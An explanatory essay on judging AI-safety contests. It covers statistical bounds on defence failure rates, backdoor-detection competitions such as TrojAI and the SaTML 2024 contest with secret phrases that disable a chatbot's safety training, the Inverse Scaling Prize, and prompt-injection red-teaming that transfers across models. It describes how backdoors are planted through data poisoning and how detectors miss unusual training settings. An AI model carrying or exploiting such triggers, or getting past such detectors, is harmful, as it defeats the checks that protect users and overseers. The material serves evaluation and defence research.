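If a defence gets through 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A defence with a higher rate would do this less than one time in twenty. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a service with a million requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day. After n clean trials, the bound is about 3/n, so a judge who wants a bound of one in a million needs about three million clean trials.

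The bound is weaker for a contest winner, because the judge picked it for its good record. Among 100 defences that each fail 0.3% of the time, about five would have a clean record by luck. A cautious judge can allow for this by replacing 5% with 0.05% in the calculation, which raises the bound to about 0.76%.

The trials also have to be independent. If 20 people each try 50 variants of one idea, a judge may learn little more from the 1,000 trials than from 20. The bound for 20 clean trials is about 14%.

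All these bounds apply only if future attempts resemble those in the test. An attacker who knows that those attempts all failed has good reason to try something else.

### Detectors and unfamiliar triggers

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone trained into a model. The model works normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner of an image. People who download models from strangers want to know whether those models contain a backdoor.

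One track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge asked entrants to tell clean image classifiers from ones with backdoors. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) counts at most 18 teams in this track. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), the organisers supplied 250 labelled models for each of four image tasks, half of them with backdoors. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best submission trained a classifier on the parameters of these 1,000 models. The classifier therefore learned to recognise backdoored models made by these organisers.

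*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) adapted the winning method to language models. The adapted version summarises the parameters in each layer with five statistics, such as the average and the maximum, and learns which patterns suggest a backdoor. On models from an established benchmark, it correctly identified all the clean ones and 69% of those with backdoors.

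The researchers then planted backdoors with unusual training settings. On a hate-speech dataset, the method's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. They also tested two detectors that search for the trigger itself, in 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger type. Each of the two unusual settings made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18.

Yan and colleagues could retrain the winning detector for another kind of model, so the method is general, but it depended on examples that resembled the test cases. Their study used a single, fairly small language model. They suggest that a detector might do better if its training examples covered a wider range of settings. That would help with settings its designers anticipated, but not necessarily with others.

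The contest covered only two types of trigger, patches and patterns blended into the whole image. Popovic and colleagues built a detector that searches for a working trigger without needing other models for comparison or access to a model's parameters. It outperformed all 39 submissions on the contest's data. It also did almost perfectly on several other types of trigger, but its designers have to specify roughly what type to look for.

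The TrojAI programme, a longer series of contests that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, allowed a more direct check. Teams submitted trojan detectors over many rounds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers ran the detectors from three image-classification rounds on one another's models. Some detectors from the second and third rounds did well on their own round, but none did well on the fourth. One team's fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably on the third, so exposure to more kinds of models apparently helped.

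In the fourth round, the testers also compared several teams' scores on the test models, on which the teams had received feedback, with their scores on other models from that round. The test scores weren't significantly better. This matches the Kaggle evidence of little adaptive overfitting, and means that the poor results on other rounds came mainly from differences between the rounds.

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge moved to language models. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one model, and entrants had to recover each trigger from the output it produced. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that recovering the planted triggers was much harder than finding other inputs that produced the same outputs. A tool that finds such other inputs can show that a model is vulnerable, but not whether anyone tampered with it. The paper also suggests that the organisers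 may have deliberately made the triggers easier to find.

A contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine learning security, used triggers that switch off a chatbot's safety training. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe how they prepared five versions of one language model, each with a different secret phrase. Entrants had to find phrases that made the answers as harmful as possible, according to a separate scoring model. Lower scores are more harmful:

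| Phrase from | Total score over five models |
|---|---|
| The organisers (the planted triggers) | −37.7 |
| TML (first) | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka (second) | −29.7 |
| Cod (third) | −20.4 |
| Nobody (no phrase added) | 12.0 |

The runner-up found one planted phrase exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. But the top two entries both narrowed their search by comparing the five models. These all came from the same original, so the pieces of text that made up each planted phrase tended to stand out. Rando and colleagues say that someone inspecting a model in practice is unlikely to have related models to compare it with. The third-placed entry did not compare the models and scored 13 points worse than the winner, although other differences between the teams may explain part of that gap.

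The organisers also made the backdoors very strong by poisoning 25% of the safety-training data when 5% would have been enough. They don't know whether the winning methods would work at lower poisoning rates.

The winning entry counts as an exploit of the test setup because it used its access to the sibling models, which was a form of leakage. The case is borderline, since the organisers supplied all five models openly and no rule forbade comparing them.

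### Failures that newer models outgrew

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, but the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which they do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that the contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, but no task met their criteria for a second prize or the grand prize.

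In one winning task, the model must answer a question using a new meaning for a familiar symbol, for example with π redefined as 462. Larger models more often used the usual meaning. In another, the model must repeat a sentence that contains a mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct the mistake.

The organisers checked the entries in two ways that other contests could copy. They tested each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants couldn't select questions that one public series of models happened to get wrong. They also had people answer a sample of the questions, and their answers matched the entrants' at least 98% of the time. Without this check, someone could have submitted true-or-false questions with the answers swapped, on which better models would score worse.

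Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, soon ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest. As model size increased, performance kept falling on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. With one worked example in the prompt, performance no longer declined steadily on those four tasks.

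Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier task and get the real question wrong, while the largest can ignore the distraction. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also warn that rising scores don't mean a model has solved the task, since the largest model often scored no better than the smallest.

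Later models did much better on several of the tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave nine of the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and varied how long the models reasoned before answering. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning. On a logic task called Modus Tollens, all three stayed above 98%. The experiment didn't vary model size, so it doesn't directly test the original trend.

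The wider phenomenon persists. The same paper introduces new tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger model that handles images and text did worse than a smaller one. When both models reasoned step by step, the larger one still did clearly worse in 96 cases, and the result reversed in 101.

So the winning entries did prove that the models of the time had these failures. Anyone who took them as a forecast that bigger models would keep getting worse would have been wrong about most of the tasks. (The four classes of winner describe methods, so they don't fit these entries, which are sets of questions.)

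Public red-teaming contests, in which people try to make AI models misbehave, also produce demonstrated failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that attacks that succeeded against one model often worked on others, which suggests that the models share weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) cautions that its own figures for this may be too high, because participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another. A few skilled participants also had a large influence on the results. If many models share the same weaknesses, using a second model as a backup adds less safety than a company might expect.

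### What a judge should require

A prize for a defence is much better evidence of safety if people attack the entry after its designers can no longer change it. The organisers could freeze the leading entries, give the code to new attackers and pay them for each successful attack. They should judge each entry by its worst result and publish how many people attacked it, for how long and with what access. Testing 107 defences this way would be too expensive, but testing five is feasible. The organisers should choose those five partly by worst-case results, because selecting by average score would have excluded the 24th-placed defence of 2017.

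The entry also needs testing on models that its designers haven't seen. If the entry is a detector, a separate team should build these models and choose its own triggers and training settings, because new models from the original process would leave the same cases untested. If the entry demonstrates a failure, testing it on new models shows how widely the failure occurs.

Judges should also measure how much an entry reduces a model's usefulness. A chatbot filter that blocks every request would never let a harmful answer through. TrojAI combined both considerations in its score for methods that remove backdoors:

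fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × U₁/U₀.

Here S is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works, U is accuracy on normal inputs, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. A method that cuts the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 72% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A method that cuts the success rate by 72% and leaves accuracy unchanged gets the same score, so the organisers should publish both factors. Reese and colleagues leave it to the user to decide how much of each is acceptable. For models without a backdoor, only the accuracy factor counts, so a method loses points if it makes them less accurate.

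False alarms are the main drawback of a backdoor detector, and a contest in which half the models have backdoors makes them look like a small problem. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In such a contest, 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, the same detector would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones among 100,000 models, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

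Someone should test the winning entry again a year or two later, with the attacks and models of that time. Athalye and Carlini could do this quickly because the winning team had released its code and trained models. Popovic and colleagues note that only the best submission to the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge has public code, so outsiders can't re-test the others. Organisers could make publication a condition of the prize and hold back part of the money until the re-test is done.

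### The case for safety contests

Kurakin and colleagues call a contest a "useful intermediate form of evaluation" for defences. It is less conclusive than a mathematical proof but more realistic than researchers testing their own defences. Someone who invents a defence has little incentive to find the attack that breaks it, and may not know whether a failed attack was just weak. Independent teams in a contest have good reasons to search harder for attacks that work.

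Contests can also give strong evidence that something is unsafe. In the 2017 contest, even the defence with the best worst-case result mislabelled 46% of the images under one attack. This was a clear warning about the whole field, especially since the attackers couldn't see the defences.

The entries and data remain useful after the contests end. Researchers tested new attacks on the 2017 defences, and the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks helped show that trends across model sizes can reverse. The repeated rounds of TrojAI gave at least one team a reason to build detectors that worked on more than just the latest models.

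Rando and colleagues found that running a security contest took a lot of time for little return, and they doubt that such contests contribute much to frontier research. But their contest did bring in new people. Two of the three winning teams could enter only because the organisers gave them grants for computing time, and most applications for these grants came from undergraduates.
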